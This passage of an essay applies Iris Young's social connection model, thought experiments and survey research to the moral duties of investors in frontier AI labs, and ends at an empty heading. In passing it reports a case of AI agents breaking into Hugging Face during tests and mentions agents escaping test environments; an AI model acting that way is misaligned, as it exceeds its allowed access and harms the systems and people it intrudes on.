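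Three examples show how Young's parameters might apply to AI investors. One is a cloud company like Amazon, which owns stock in a lab, rents it chips and resells its models. Another is a venture fund that backed a lab early and has a seat on its board. The last is a bus driver whose pension contributions go into an index fund, which buys Anthropic shares when the company joins the index. The driver never chose Anthropic and may not know she owns any of it. Young did not write about AI investors, so the verdicts on these three extend her account, and she might have disagreed with them.

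All three take part in the process that pays for frontier AI. The cloud company's money went straight to the lab, while the driver's probably went to whoever sold the shares. Peat thought this difference mattered a great deal, but it matters less to Young, because she does not require a traceable effect. Labs can raise enormous sums partly because many people, like the driver, will later put their savings into the shares. It is harder to say where connection stops, because the driver's passengers may use Claude at work and an electrician may have wired a data centre. The political theorist Maeve McKeown wrote *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) to clarify what "connection" means in Young's work.

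### Power

Young defines power as influence over the processes that produce an injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* explains that people should focus where they have more capacity to change these processes, which may mean targeting a few key players who can change their own conduct and influence others. In the clothing trade, the big brands are better targets than the owners of small factories, who can change little.

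The cloud company has the most power of the three investors, if it has any real hold over the lab. It could refuse to resell a model until outside testers had examined it. If it also resells other labs' models, it could demand the same tests from all of them. Young's account gives this power particular importance because using it would change the terms on which the labs compete, not just handicap one of them.

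The venture fund's board seat gives it a voice and a vote on some decisions. It probably had more power before it invested, when the lab needed the money and the fund could still ask for conditions. An early backer has less leverage over a lab as the lab gets richer, but the fund keeps its full bargaining power with the next start-up that asks for money. The driver has almost no power. She can write to the people who run her pension scheme, or move to another fund if the scheme offers one.

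It is unclear whether a company has power in Young's sense if nobody there has the job of using that power. At the talk, a woman who worked for IBM said she knew of no part of the company that had a mandate to deal with injustices in production. Young replied that some corporations have ethics offices but that the pressure to act mostly comes from outside. A cloud company could have the same gap if its sales staff, investment team and lawyers each assume that the safety of the lab's models is someone else's job.

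### Privilege

Privilege is different from power. Privileged people benefit from a structure and can usually change their habits without much hardship. A middle-class shopper can pay more for clothes or give up a brand, while someone on the minimum wage may have to buy whatever is cheapest.

The cloud company also ranks high on this parameter. It earns fees from the lab's models and rent from its chips, and it could forgo a few months of either. The venture fund's partners may make a fortune if the lab succeeds, but much of the money they manage belongs to others, such as universities and pension schemes. A partner could give up some of his own profit at no one else's expense, but if he sacrificed the fund's returns, these investors would lose money too.

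The driver benefits a little, and she could not easily afford a smaller pension. A well-paid manager at the same bus company may save in the same fund and have much more freedom to choose another fund. Both are passive funders with equally little power over Anthropic, but Young's account can require more of the manager.

The privilege parameter fits AI less neatly because privileged people may not escape the harm. Owning Nike shares doesn't expose anyone to sweatshop work, but a severe enough AI catastrophe would kill the cloud company's executives along with the driver. Smaller disasters look more like Young's cases. A cyberattack that shut down public hospitals would hurt people who could not pay for private treatment more than those who could. For the worst risks, privilege mostly indicates who has the means to act.

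### Interest

Under Young's most surprising parameter, victims have responsibilities too. Sweatshop workers have the strongest interest in ending sweatshops, and they know the factories better than campaigners do. Young cites research finding that employer-sponsored monitoring often fails, or even harms workers, when they have no real part in it. Workers therefore share the responsibility, although they usually need outside support to act on it where the authorities block unions.

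Nearly everybody has an interest in preventing an AI catastrophe, but the driver also has a financial interest, because her fund owns shares in the whole index. Suppose Anthropic makes up 2% of the fund and a reckless release doubles Anthropic's value. Her savings rise by 2%. If the release also leads to cyberattacks that lower the value of the other companies by 3%, she loses 2.94% of her savings, which is more than she gained. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why someone with a small part of everything may want more caution than someone with a large part of one lab.

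The venture fund is in the opposite position. It can lose no more than it paid for its stake in a lab, while its possible gain has no fixed limit, and strangers bear most of any wider damage. As people, the partners want to survive as much as the driver does, but the fund's finances give them a reason to gamble. The cloud company is somewhere between the two because it has a large stake in the lab, but an attack on the internet would also hurt the rest of its business.

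Interest hardly distinguishes investors from anyone else, since almost everyone is a potential victim. Young's reason for involving victims also does not carry over, because the driver has no special knowledge of the danger, while a seamstress knows which exits are blocked. The people with that kind of knowledge are lab employees and the outsiders who test the models. Although they are much better paid than the garment workers, they may be closer to them than any investor is.

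### Collective ability

Some people can act because they already belong to an organisation that can coordinate many like-minded people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives student associations, religious groups, unions and stockholder groups as examples. A city council could also play this role in the anti-sweatshop movement. In April 2003, Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to buy clothing for city staff only from manufacturers that met certain labour conditions.

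This parameter changes the driver's position most. She can do nothing alone, but her union might persuade the pension scheme to press the firm that runs the index fund, and that firm may hold shares on behalf of millions of savers. Even so, votes have little effect against the majority that Anthropic's founders hold, so the savers would still depend mainly on publicity and on larger investors.

Venture funds are better placed to coordinate than they may admit. There are relatively few of them, they often invest together, and several could agree not to fund any lab that refused outside inspection. Two cloud companies could in principle make the same agreement, with greater effect. But they compete with each other, and competition law may restrict agreements between rivals to withhold products.

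It is unclear whose ability this is. The driver shares the responsibility, but the fund's managers have the organisation and the means, and she did not choose them. If they do nothing, it seems harsh to say she has failed. Young would probably say her part is to press the managers to act, which is a small thing and may be all anyone can ask of her.

### When the parameters conflict

The cloud company has the most power and gains a great deal from the current arrangement, while the driver has very little power and a strong reason to want change. The clothing trade has the same pattern, because brands have more influence over factories than anyone else and also make large profits from them. Young acknowledged this at the Carnegie talk, accepting that not everyone with power will want to use it.

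Her solution is for people with an interest in change to put pressure on people with power. She wanted citizens to criticise powerful agents who encourage or allow injustices, and one chapter of her book ends by calling for "vocal criticism, organized contestation, a measure of indignation, and concerted public pressure". On this view, the cloud company should use its influence over the lab, and the driver, with her union and other savers, should give the company a reason to do so.

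But Young does not say how to weigh the parameters against each other. A partner at the venture fund with one spare day a month for AI safety could use it to question the lab's executives at board meetings, where he has some power, or to organise other funds, where he has useful contacts. Young would let him decide, since she gives people much discretion about how to act on a shared responsibility. This seems reasonable for one person choosing between two useful projects, but it is less helpful for outsiders who want to know whether the cloud company has done enough.

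Young's interest parameter is harder to apply to Google, which competes with Anthropic as well as investing in it. Young had in mind an interest in changing an unjust process, but Google's commercial interest is in holding back one competitor. It could look like the ideal investor to restrain Anthropic, because it has power and might gain from a slowdown. However, it might resist any measure that slowed its own Gemini models as much, so its commercial interest gives it a reason to press for delay at Anthropic but not for common standards.

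### Whether AI risk is structural

Young distinguished structural injustice from the wrongful action of an individual agent, and some AI risks look more like individual wrongdoing. There are only a few frontier labs. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators could trace the attack to one company's tests. If a lab's executives knowingly released a dangerous model, they would deserve blame for what followed, much as Young blames factory bosses who put output above workers' health. An investor who knew about the danger and urged them on would also deserve some of the blame.

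The competition between labs fits her model better. A lab's chief executive says that he cannot slow down alone because his rivals will carry on, and a factory owner says the same about raising wages. The usual argument for legal labour standards is that they stop ruthless employers from undercutting decent ones, and OpenAI's request in November for common standards follows the same reasoning. But the comparison does not entirely favour the labs, because many sweatshop owners are close to bankruptcy, whereas Anthropic has a vast cash reserve to set against its future bills.

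The AI case also differs from sweatshops in that sweatshop workers are already suffering, while an AI catastrophe may never happen. One could reply that it is already unjust for a handful of companies to endanger billions of people without asking them, while the companies' owners take much of the profit. That is a plausible extension of Young's definition, but it depends on the disputed claim that the danger is substantial. People who think the risk is tiny would see no injustice for investors to remedy.

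Young's claim that people can fulfil this responsibility only through collective action is also doubtful for AI investors. She was surely right that one shopper's boycott does not change conditions in a factory, but a cloud company might be able to delay a dangerous release by itself, and it would be odd to tell it to find partners first. Young could answer that delaying one release does not change the race between the labs. If so, her model describes what investors should do about the race, and other principles have to cover a single emergency.

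Most published work applying Young's ideas to AI concerns bias and inequality. The philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Désirée Lim have proposed structural injustice as a foundation for governing AI, with racial bias as a central example. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) suggests discussing with students how a rule for self-driving vehicles might entrench injustice across a system although nobody involved is to blame. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) compares the harms of automated decisions to Young's account and assumes that the people who build and use such systems must answer for their effects on society. *Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* covers business more generally and considers outsourcing, subcontracting and app-based platforms, in which the parties are "not-quite-arm's-length". That phrase would also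 suit a cloud company that owns shares in a lab, supplies it and sells its products.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which concerns the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models, comes closest to the question of power. It relies on a distinction that McKeown added to Young's account. Some structural injustices are *pure*, meaning that they result from many people's acceptable conduct, with no ill intent. Others are *avoidable*, because powerful agents could change the structure but don't. McKeown thinks that homelessness is avoidable, although Young treated it simply as structural. McKeown also thinks that powerful agents have a moral responsibility to change avoidable injustices, and *The Benchmark Trap* classes the injustices of AI benchmarking as avoidable.

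If the race between the labs is avoidable in McKeown's sense, a strategic backer with the power to change it has a weightier responsibility than the driver. This restores part of the moral premise, since capacity now affects the kind of responsibility as well as its size. But influence over one lab may not be enough to change the race.

### Criticisms and replies

Barry and Macdonald think Young gave up on liability too soon. She assumed that a person is liable only if the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without their action. Suppose ten people push a rock down a hill and it crushes a car, though any five of them could have moved it. No single person's push was necessary, but all ten can still be liable for the damage. Similarly, an investor in a reckless lab could not excuse itself by saying that others would have supplied the money.

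They would extend liability to anyone who could reasonably have foreseen a harm and could have avoided contributing to it without great sacrifice. They also count information and abilities that a person could have acquired with reasonable effort, so an investor that deliberately asked no questions would still be answerable. On this version, the cloud company and the venture fund are probably liable for some of what a reckless lab does, and the driver, who could hardly have foreseen anything, is not. Young's supporters can reply that liability leaves out participants like the driver, and that an accusation may make investors defensive when the aim is to get their help.

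*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* approves of how Young's model directs Americans towards abolishing the institutions behind unjust wars, but objects that it plays down their guilt for re-electing George W. Bush during the Iraq war. An investor who voted to keep reckless directors in office would likewise deserve blame for a specific act.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, objected that people cannot put off a forward-looking responsibility forever without becoming blameworthy. If the cloud company accepts in 2026 that it should press for independent testing and has done nothing by 2028, it has a past failure to answer for, and it seems evasive to talk only about what it should do next. Young allowed that people who do too little deserve criticism, as the critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, but she wanted to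 keep criticism separate from blame, a distinction that is hard to see when someone has ignored a duty for years.

Young's defenders could concede that people who neglect their responsibility are to blame for the neglect. The responsibility itself would still come from taking part. A chief executive who takes over a failing company is not to blame for its troubles, but she would be to blame for ignoring them, and that does not make her job a punishment. The concession matters a good deal for AI investors because they may have little time. Someone who shares Amodei's fear of a dangerous swarm within a year cannot claim much discretion about when to start.

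Other critics think that the model spreads responsibility too widely. Gordon worries that if everyone has political responsibility, it becomes almost metaphysical, like the guilt that survivors feel over deaths they could not have prevented. Limiting it to what people can reasonably do would help, but he thinks this changes the argument, because it no longer applies to everyone. The political philosopher Carol Gould objects that giving responsibilities to victims comes close to blaming them. The driver, who is both an investor and a potential victim, might say that she already has enough to do. McKeown answers that people who cannot act on the responsibility are excused from it. Others may have the responsibility, but weightier ones, such as looking after their children, override it.

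Godoy (2013), in *Reconceiving Responsibility*, asks who decides that an injustice exists. He thinks wealthy consumers are paternalistic if they take charge of distant workers' problems without the workers' agreement. In the 1990s, a UN-backed ban on child labour in farms and textile factories left many children without an income, and some turned to sex work or more dangerous jobs. Young was aware of the problem, but Godoy does not see how people could settle such questions across borders without democratic institutions. Nobody has asked the world's population how much AI risk it would accept in return for better medicine. Many people might resent a cloud company that used its power to make this choice for everyone, even if it chose caution.

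The hardest question for Young is why power should matter so much once a person is connected to an injustice and not at all before. Suppose a retired engineer who owns no shares has discovered a cheap way to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments. If he has no part in the industry, he has no responsibility under her model to tell the labs, however easily he could. Young might reply that he has a general duty to help, which is separate from justice. She might also say, as McKeown does, that everyone in the global economy is connected to all its injustices. But if everyone is connected, connection no longer separates the investors from anyone else, and the differences in what they owe must come mainly from the parameters, the most important of which is power.

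## Paired cases and experiments on whether power adds a duty

If Amazon owes the public more than a small shareholder does, the reason could be its power or its larger contribution. Philosophers often test such explanations by inventing two cases that differ in one respect and asking whether the verdict changes. Psychologists similarly give two groups of people almost the same story.

Suppose a lab's own tests show that its next model could run large cyberattacks. The managers plan to release it on Friday and fix the fault later. A month's delay would let them fix it first, and no rival has a model as dangerous, so the replacement effect does not weaken the case for delay. What an investor should do may depend on its stake, its power, how it got that power, and what would be lost by using it.

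### Equal stakes, but only one veto

Two insurance companies each bought $1 billion of new shares in the lab on the same day. The founders wanted one outside check on dangerous releases, so they drew lots and gave one insurer a veto. The two insurers have contributed equally to the model and will profit equally from it, and they differ only in that one has the veto.

The insurer with the veto surely ought to use it. If it keeps quiet and the model disables a group of hospitals, people will blame it more than the other insurer, and contribution cannot explain the difference because both contributed equally. So power matters morally, but the case does not show why, because power would make the same difference here whether it creates a duty, is a condition for having one or determines how large the duty is.

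The insurer without a veto may also have a duty to act, since it could phone the insurer with the veto and urge it to use it. If nobody answers, it can do nothing before Friday, so it seems to have no remaining duty to restrain the lab. But if the release goes badly, it may owe the victims part of its profits, because its money helped train the model.

Someone could object that the founders gave the insurer a veto so that it would use it. A lifeguard must watch the water because she accepted the job, even if others on the beach swim better, and the insurer may have accepted a similar job. But suppose a clerk copied the veto into the contract from an old file by mistake, and the insurer first notices it on Thursday. It would still seem wrong for the insurer to do nothing, so its duty does not depend entirely on having accepted a job.

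### Leverage without a stake

Both insurers had a stake, so comparing them cannot show whether power alone is enough to create a special duty. A better comparison is between a hospital group with leverage but no stake and a university endowment with a stake but no leverage. The hospital group is negotiating to become the lab's biggest customer. It has paid nothing yet, but the lab wants the contract so much that it would delay the release if the group asked. The endowment bought new non-voting shares, which helped pay for the model, and the lab does not answer its letters.

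The hospital group should ask for the delay, since doing so takes only a phone call. It owns no shares and has paid for nothing, so only its ability to help can explain this duty. The case is good evidence for the first half of the moral premise and for treating ability as a source of duties. But this duty, like the one Singer describes, does not depend on investment.

But many people would hesitate to say that the hospital group must ask if the lab would take offence and withdraw a discount worth $50 million, forcing the group to close some wards. Now suppose that the group had earlier paid for much of the model's training. The same loss looks like a weaker excuse, because the group would be dealing with a danger it had helped to create. Contribution would then affect what Barry and Macdonald call the stringency of a duty, even if power is enough to create one. Strategic backers have contributed,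 so those with power should probably accept larger losses than an outsider with the same influence.

The endowment has no duty to stop Friday's release, but it can refuse to buy more shares until the lab changes its practices. It could also set aside some of its gains for victims. The hospital group has no shares or gains, so it owes nothing of this kind. The two have different duties, and it may be pointless to ask which owes more.

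### Refusing the votes

Two investment funds hold equal amounts of the lab's non-voting stock, and neither can do anything about the release. The lab offered the first fund voting shares at the same price, but the fund chose shares without votes because its lawyers warned that having votes might give it a duty to use them. The lab never offered votes to the second fund. The two funds differ only in how they became powerless, which matters in practice because Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes.

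If an investor's duties depend on the power it has now, neither fund has a duty to restrain the lab, so the moral premise seems to give investors a reason to stay powerless. Suppose a fund thinks there is a 10% chance that having votes would one day oblige it to block a release, at a cost of $30 million. Refusing the votes saves it an expected $3 million. If most investors reason like this, labs can easily sell stock without votes, few outsiders will have any power to stop a reckless release, and the harm the premise is meant to prevent becomes more likely.

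Defenders of the premise can reply that people sometimes have a duty to keep or acquire capacity. Such cases can be covered by the rule that compares pH, the expected harm an action prevents, with the burden c. Let q be the probability that the lab will attempt a release that needs blocking, and let a be the cost of getting the votes beforehand. Under this rule, an investor should get the votes if q(pH − c) is greater than a.

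Suppose a cyberattack would do $10 billion of damage, and using the votes would lower its probability by 50 percentage points but cost the fund $30 million. If q is 10%, having the votes is worth almost $500 million on average, after subtracting the fund's loss from the public's gain. The fund that refused the votes could have had them at no extra cost, but the other fund could not have bought them at any price, so it had no duty to get them.

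This explains the difference between the funds without asking about their motives, but the rule does not require a stake, so a rich stranger who could buy a block of voting shares would have a duty to do so. Singer might accept this. Anyone who thinks the stranger may leave the lab alone needs a further reason why the fund had to keep its power to restrain the lab, such as its having paid for the lab's work. Ability is then a condition of a duty that comes from something else, and the fund is like the babysitter who gets drunk. Of the three roles, this pair of cases best fits that of a condition.

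Giving investors more votes would not always make a lab safer. A fund that wants quick profits might vote for an early release, in which case p is negative and the fund does more good without votes. In 2023, OpenAI's investors used their influence to help restore a chief executive the board had dismissed. A fund could refuse votes to protect a cautious founder's independence. Outsiders would struggle to tell this fund from the one that followed its lawyers' advice, though only a fund trying to escape its duties deserves blame.

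Another reply is that both funds contributed the same amount to the model, and refusing votes does not undo that. Each may owe part of the cost of any damage, and each should refuse to supply a reckless lab with more money. An investor can avoid these duties only by not investing. This closes much of the loophole, but it cannot explain why refusing the votes seems worse than never having been offered them. It also does not cover a fund that bought its shares from another shareholder, if Peat is right that such purchases differ from supplying new money. The two replies are stronger together. Both funds owe something because they paid, and the one that refused the votes is also at fault for giving up the power to restrain the lab.

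### Equal power, unequal costs

A software company and a robot maker have equal stakes in the lab, and each can veto the release. A month's delay would cost the software company $10 million. The robot maker has designed all its products around the new model, so the delay would cost it $2 billion and might ruin it.

The software company should use its veto. If it refuses, the simple expected-value calculation implies that the robot maker must act, since a 50-percentage-point cut in the probability of an attack that would cause $10 billion in damage is worth $5 billion. Many people would still hesitate to condemn the robot maker, as they would hesitate to condemn Vera for staying ashore if Tom refused to swim. The two companies have the same legal power and differ only in what using it would cost them, yet they owe different things. This favours treating ability as a matter of scale. People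 who treat ability as the source of duties can also explain the result if they count a company as more able to help when helping costs it less.

But investors partly choose their own costs. Suppose the robot maker learned about the fault and then signed contracts with heavy penalties for late delivery, so that nobody could expect it to use its veto. This would be another way of staying powerless, and the penalties should not excuse the company. Power and cost also tend to rise together among real investors, because the same business tie creates both. A cloud company can threaten to stop reselling a model only if it already resells it, and it would lose the fees if it carried out the threat.

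### What surveys can add

All these verdicts rely on intuitions that may be common only among people who enjoy such puzzles. Surveys can show how widely other people share them, but not what anyone ought to do. Even if 90% of respondents thought the insurer was free to ignore its veto, they might be wrong. Singer would say so, because he thinks ordinary standards are too lax.

Surveys are more useful when philosophers claim that a principle belongs to common sense, because this is a claim about what ordinary people think. They can also show which verdicts change with the wording of the question, and philosophers should trust those less. Most of the relevant experiments concern broken promises, group tasks and small sums of money. People might judge differently when the harm would be enormous but may never happen.

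### Ability and "ought"

The negative half of the moral premise is that there is no duty without capacity. Most philosophers accept a more general principle, "ought implies can", which holds that a person is obligated to do something only if they can do it. In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, Buckwalter and Turri (2015) ran eight experiments to test whether ordinary people accept it too.

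In one experiment, 80 Americans recruited online read about Walter, who has promised to collect Brown from the airport but cannot go because of a serious car accident or clinical depression. Participants chose among four statements, which combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". In a second experiment, 160 people read about Michael, a playground safety worker who sees broken glass where children play barefoot but has a sudden paralysis of the legs or a panic attack. Some were asked whether he "ought" to pick up the glass, and others whether he had a "duty" to. The table gives the share who chose the statement that the man had the obligation but was unable to fulfil it, the share who later agreed that he was "literally unable" to act, and how much blame they thought he deserved, from 1 (strongly disagreeing that he deserved any) to 7.

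| Story and wording | Obligated but unable | "Literally unable" | Average blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accident, "obligated" | 80% | 100% | 1.95 |
| Depression, "obligated" | 88% | 32% | 4.49 |
| Paralysis, "ought" | 98% | 100% | 2.18 |
| Panic attack, "ought" | 89% | 51% | 4.11 |
| Paralysis, "duty" | 88% | 95% | 2.32 |
| Panic attack, "duty" | 95% | 71% | 4.10 |

The accident and the paralysis are the best tests, because nearly everyone agreed that the men could not act. Large majorities still said that the obligation remained, but few blamed the men. In a third experiment, with 164 people, 89% of those who imagined having made Walter's promise themselves said that they would be obligated but unable, against 76% of those who read about Walter. In a later experiment, making the consequences more serious did not change the pattern. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that common sense rejects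 "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

If they are right, ordinary people also reject the negative half of the moral premise. But Walter had made a promise and Michael had a job, so both had an obligation before they lost the ability to fulfil it. The experiments do not show whether people would think a paralysed stranger who happened to see the glass had an obligation. They also do not test whether ability alone can create a duty, which would require a case with a healthy passer-by who has no job at the playground. At most, the results suggest that if the endowment already had a duty because of its contribution, it could keep that duty even when it has no influence over the lab.

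The results are also in dispute. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, argue that problems in the design may have produced them, and report that with an improved design people judge that obligation depends on ability. One possible problem is that none of the four statements let participants say that Walter had been obligated until the accident and no longer was. Someone who wanted to acknowledge his promise may have chosen "obligated but unable" as the closest answer.

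Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, found that most participants thought a man ought to keep a promise he was unable to keep, but only if he was to blame for being unable. If a man promises to meet a friend at six and deliberately sets out too late, people tend to say that he still ought to be there at six. They would not say this if his train had broken down. The two funds differ in a very similar way, which suggests that many people would hold the fund that refused votes to a duty it can no longer fulfil, and excuse the other fund. But they may be using "ought" to express disapproval, blaming the fund for its earlier choice without thinking it has a duty now.

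Philosophers also have an argument for "ought implies can" that does not depend on surveys. According to *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024), the principle would explain why people cannot rationally deliberate about doing something impossible. The endowment cannot sensibly spend Thursday evening deciding whether to block the release. If "ought" is a guide for people deciding what to do, the endowment has no obligation to block it. Observers who judge Walter may be using the word differently, to say that he still owes Brown an apology or a taxi fare. A duty to restrain a lab concerns what to do next, so the deliberative use of "ought" seems to fit it better.

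### Decisive acts and shared blame

When several investors could have stopped a release, people have to divide the responsibility among them. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) proposes that people consider both *pivotality*, which is whether a person's act made a difference to the outcome, and *criticality*, which is how important the person seemed for the outcome before anybody acted. The paper reports that this model explains the results of earlier studies and that a new experiment varying both factors supported it.

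In a formula by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, a person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made that person's act decisive. Suppose that two cloud companies both stay silent about a dangerous model, and that the lab would have delayed it if either had asked. Each could have changed the outcome alone, so k is 0 and each is fully responsible. If the lab would have delayed it only at the request of both, each needed the other to ask, so k is 1 and each has a responsibility of ½. If in this second case one company asks and the other stays silent, the silent company is decisive and its responsibility rises to 1. If a delay had required requests from 500,001 savers and nobody asked, each would have a responsibility of only 1/500,001.

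*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012), an earlier paper by the same three psychologists, found in three experiments that blame also depends on how many ways a person could have been decisive. Some tasks required both of two group members to succeed, while others required only one of them. Suppose a lab's investors include its chip supplier and two resellers, and the lab will delay a model only if the supplier and at least one reseller ask. The supplier can be decisive in three situations, since one reseller, the other or both might ask. Each reseller can be decisive in only one, when the supplier has asked and the other reseller has not. If people judge investors as they judged these groups, they will blame the supplier more than either reseller if the lab does not delay the model.

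These experiments suggest that people would blame the insurer with the veto more than the one without it, and would hardly blame savers at all. But they measure responsibility for an outcome, and a duty has to guide people before they know the outcome. Two cloud companies that must act together should both ask for the delay, even though the formula would give each only half the responsibility for failing. If the lab needed ten requests and nobody made one, each backer would bear only a tenth of the responsibility, though Singer would not excuse anyone because the others were silent. Criticality is closer to a duty, because people judge it before anyone has acted. An investor who everyone believes can stop the lab should expect more blame than one whose power nobody knew about.

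### Whether investors care about making a difference

Other experiments have tested what investors will pay for rather than what they think they owe. In the main part of *The moral preferences of investors* (Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues, 2025), 832 people who had passed a quiz on the rules made 2,496 bids, with real money, for shares in imaginary companies. Each person bid on a company that gave part of its profit to charity, one that took money away from charity, and one that did neither. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid more bought the share at that price. Under this rule, bidders do best by bidding what a share is worth to them.

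Suppose a company makes 80 cents, gives 30 to charity and pays 50 to the shareholder. A selfish person should bid 50 cents for the share. In one version of the experiment, the charity received its 30 cents whoever owned the share, so a person who cared only about results should also have bid 50. In the other, the charity received the money only if the participant bought the share, so a person who cared about results should have bid more.

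For each additional dollar to charity, bids rose by 37 cents when the purchase made no difference and by 55 cents when it was decisive. The gap was not statistically significant (p = .13), and Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that participants wanted to own decent companies and showed little interest in having an effect. In most versions, participants could also give directly to charity, which would certainly have helped, but only 174 of the 718 with that option did.

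Their evidence does not rule out a real gap. The estimated difference was 18 cents, but the published standard errors imply that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to 41 cents. In a separate test with stakes five times as large, 245 people raised their bids by 30 cents per dollar when their purchase made no difference and by 56 cents when it did. That difference was not significant either (p = .175). The average of the two differences, weighted by precision, is about 20 cents, with a range of roughly 1 to 39 cents. This rough calculation suggests investors may care somewhat about being decisive. They clearly care about what they own even when their purchase changes nothing, which fits Young's emphasis on taking part better than Singer's emphasis on preventing harm.

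A related experiment varied the size of the benefit but kept the investor's power the same. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, recruited experienced private investors from a Dutch investor protection group, 196 of whom entered the main analysis. Each chose repeatedly between two otherwise equivalent €1,000 investments, one of which also cut carbon dioxide emissions, as the fees changed. Investors who read that this investment would save half a tonne were willing to pay an average of €42.49 extra for it. Those who read that it would save five tonnes were willing to pay €48.78 extra, which was not significantly more (p = .363).

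The participants had read the information correctly, since 95% could recall the exact saving afterwards. They also responded to other numbers. When the researchers varied past returns, an advantage ten times as large raised the extra fee that investors would pay from €12.82 to €121.22. Wealthy people who specialised in impact investing, meaning investment with a social or environmental purpose, were no more sensitive to the amount of carbon saved.

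*Financing Climate Protection* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eller and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this study with 1,219 German retail investors, each of whom considered two funds that differed tenfold in their emissions savings. People who read the figures as plain text would pay only 3% more for five tonnes than for half a tonne, and about 20% more for half a tonne than for a twentieth of a tonne. Other participants saw the savings as a score out of five green leaves, under either a strict or a loose standard. Under the strict standard, 21% would pay more than twice as much for the better fund, compared with 14% without a label and 9% under the loose standard. Even with strict labels, a third would pay the same for both funds.

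Shoppers behave similarly. In a field experiment with an online supermarket, Rodemeier (*Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*) found that customers who could buy carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, responded to the price but not to the amount of carbon saved. In a survey, consumers said they would pay €238 per tonne. People's stated moral views may therefore be a poor guide to what they will sacrifice, since someone who tells a psychologist that an insurer must use its veto whatever the cost bears none of that cost.

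A fund manager could charge extra for a "responsible AI" fund that holds shares in a frontier lab, whether or not the fund has any influence over the lab. If savers pay to feel good about what they own, as Heeb and colleagues suggest, the manager has little financial reason to acquire votes or use them. Savers who want their money to make AI safer would have to ask how the fund votes, what it says to the lab's managers, and whether those managers have ever changed a decision as a result.

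## Human rights standards on investor leverage

Since 2000, the United Nations and other international bodies have argued about how far a company is responsible for harm that others cause. An early answer was that its responsibility extends as far as its influence, which is close to the moral premise linking capacity to duty. John Ruggie, the political scientist who wrote the standards the UN adopted in 2011, rejected this answer, while the legal scholar Stepan Wood defended a qualified version of it. Officials later applied the UN's standards to investors, including small ones.

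### Spheres of influence

The UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme begun in 2000, urges its member companies to follow ten principles "within their sphere of influence". Companies pictured the sphere as a set of circles, with employees in the middle, followed by suppliers, the marketplace, the community and governments. A company's influence, and presumably its responsibility, shrank with each circle outwards. Ruggie's *Clarifying the Concepts of "Sphere of influence" and "Complicity"* (2008) reports on a survey of the world's 500 largest firms, in which respondents seemed to rank their obligations in about this order, except that mining and oil companies put communities ahead of suppliers. None of the circles covers companies in which a firm owns shares.

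In 2003 a UN expert body proposed making the idea binding. Its draft Norms would have obliged companies to protect and promote human rights "within their respective spheres of activity and influence". Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, points out that these obligations were of the same general type as a government's, so the two differed mainly in the size of the sphere. David Weissbrodt, the Norms' main author, thought that larger businesses had greater responsibility because they generally had more influence. On this view, Amazon's duty to restrain Anthropic would depend directly on its power over the company.

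The UN's Commission on Human Rights replied in 2004 that it had not asked for the Norms and that they had no legal standing. A year later it requested a special representative to clarify companies' responsibilities, and Ruggie, the main drafter of the Global Compact, got the job.

### Ruggie's objections

Ruggie found that "influence" had two meanings, *impact* and *leverage*. A clothing company has an impact on workers if it insists on prices so low that its supplier makes them work unpaid overtime. A company that could persuade a supplier to unlock its fire exits has leverage, even if it had nothing to do with locking them. Ruggie defined the corporate responsibility to respect human rights as, essentially, doing no harm. This responsibility covers impact, but he thought it covers leverage only in particular circumstances.

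Ruggie argued that basing responsibility on leverage assumes that "can implies ought", which is the reverse of "ought implies can" and does not follow from it. If it were true, a company would be responsible for harms it had not contributed to. Ruggie was happy for companies to help voluntarily. Wood agrees with him this far, and gives the example of a prosperous Canadian company with no business, suppliers or shareholders in Cambodia. On that principle, the company would have to help Cambodian children simply because it could.

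The example will not persuade everyone. Singer thinks rich people must help distant children simply because they can, and he might see no reason to exempt a rich company. Ruggie mostly asserts that there is no responsibility without some part in the harm, which Singer denies. Someone who finds Singer too demanding will probably side with Ruggie, but Ruggie's report gives readers little reason to change their minds.

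Ruggie's worry about manipulation is a stronger argument. A government could deliberately neglect its duties in the hope that public pressure would make a company do the work, which he called "strategic gaming" in a 2010 report. Similarly, if officials knew that Amazon would pay to have every Anthropic model tested, they would have less reason to set up a public testing agency, and Anthropic would have less reason to test its models well.

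This is a good reason to write a public standard carefully, but it shows less about what a particular backer ought to do. A man who stops visiting his sick mother because he knows his sister will go has behaved badly, but his sister should not stay at home to teach him a lesson. Likewise, if a dangerous model is about to be released, Amazon cannot refuse to act merely because a regulator should have acted first. Wood also suspects that Ruggie exaggerated the danger of manipulation.

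Ruggie also disliked the way companies measured influence by closeness, because an internet provider can violate the privacy of customers thousands of miles away. He considered replacing influence with control or causation, but companies could then have ignored abuses by suppliers they did not legally control. He settled on the harm that results from a company's activities and from "the relationships connected to those activities", which left room to include investments.

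Wood adds three reasons from the philosopher Tom Sorell for not treating wealth and power alone as sources of responsibility. Companies can meet many of their obligations without being rich, and the risk of abuse depends more on where and how they work than on their size. If obligations came from wealth, a huge company that fell on hard times would also lose its obligations, but Sorell thinks it would keep them and become less able to fulfil them. Ability is then a condition of the duty rather than its source, as it seemed to be for the fund that refused votes.

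### The drafting of ISO 26000

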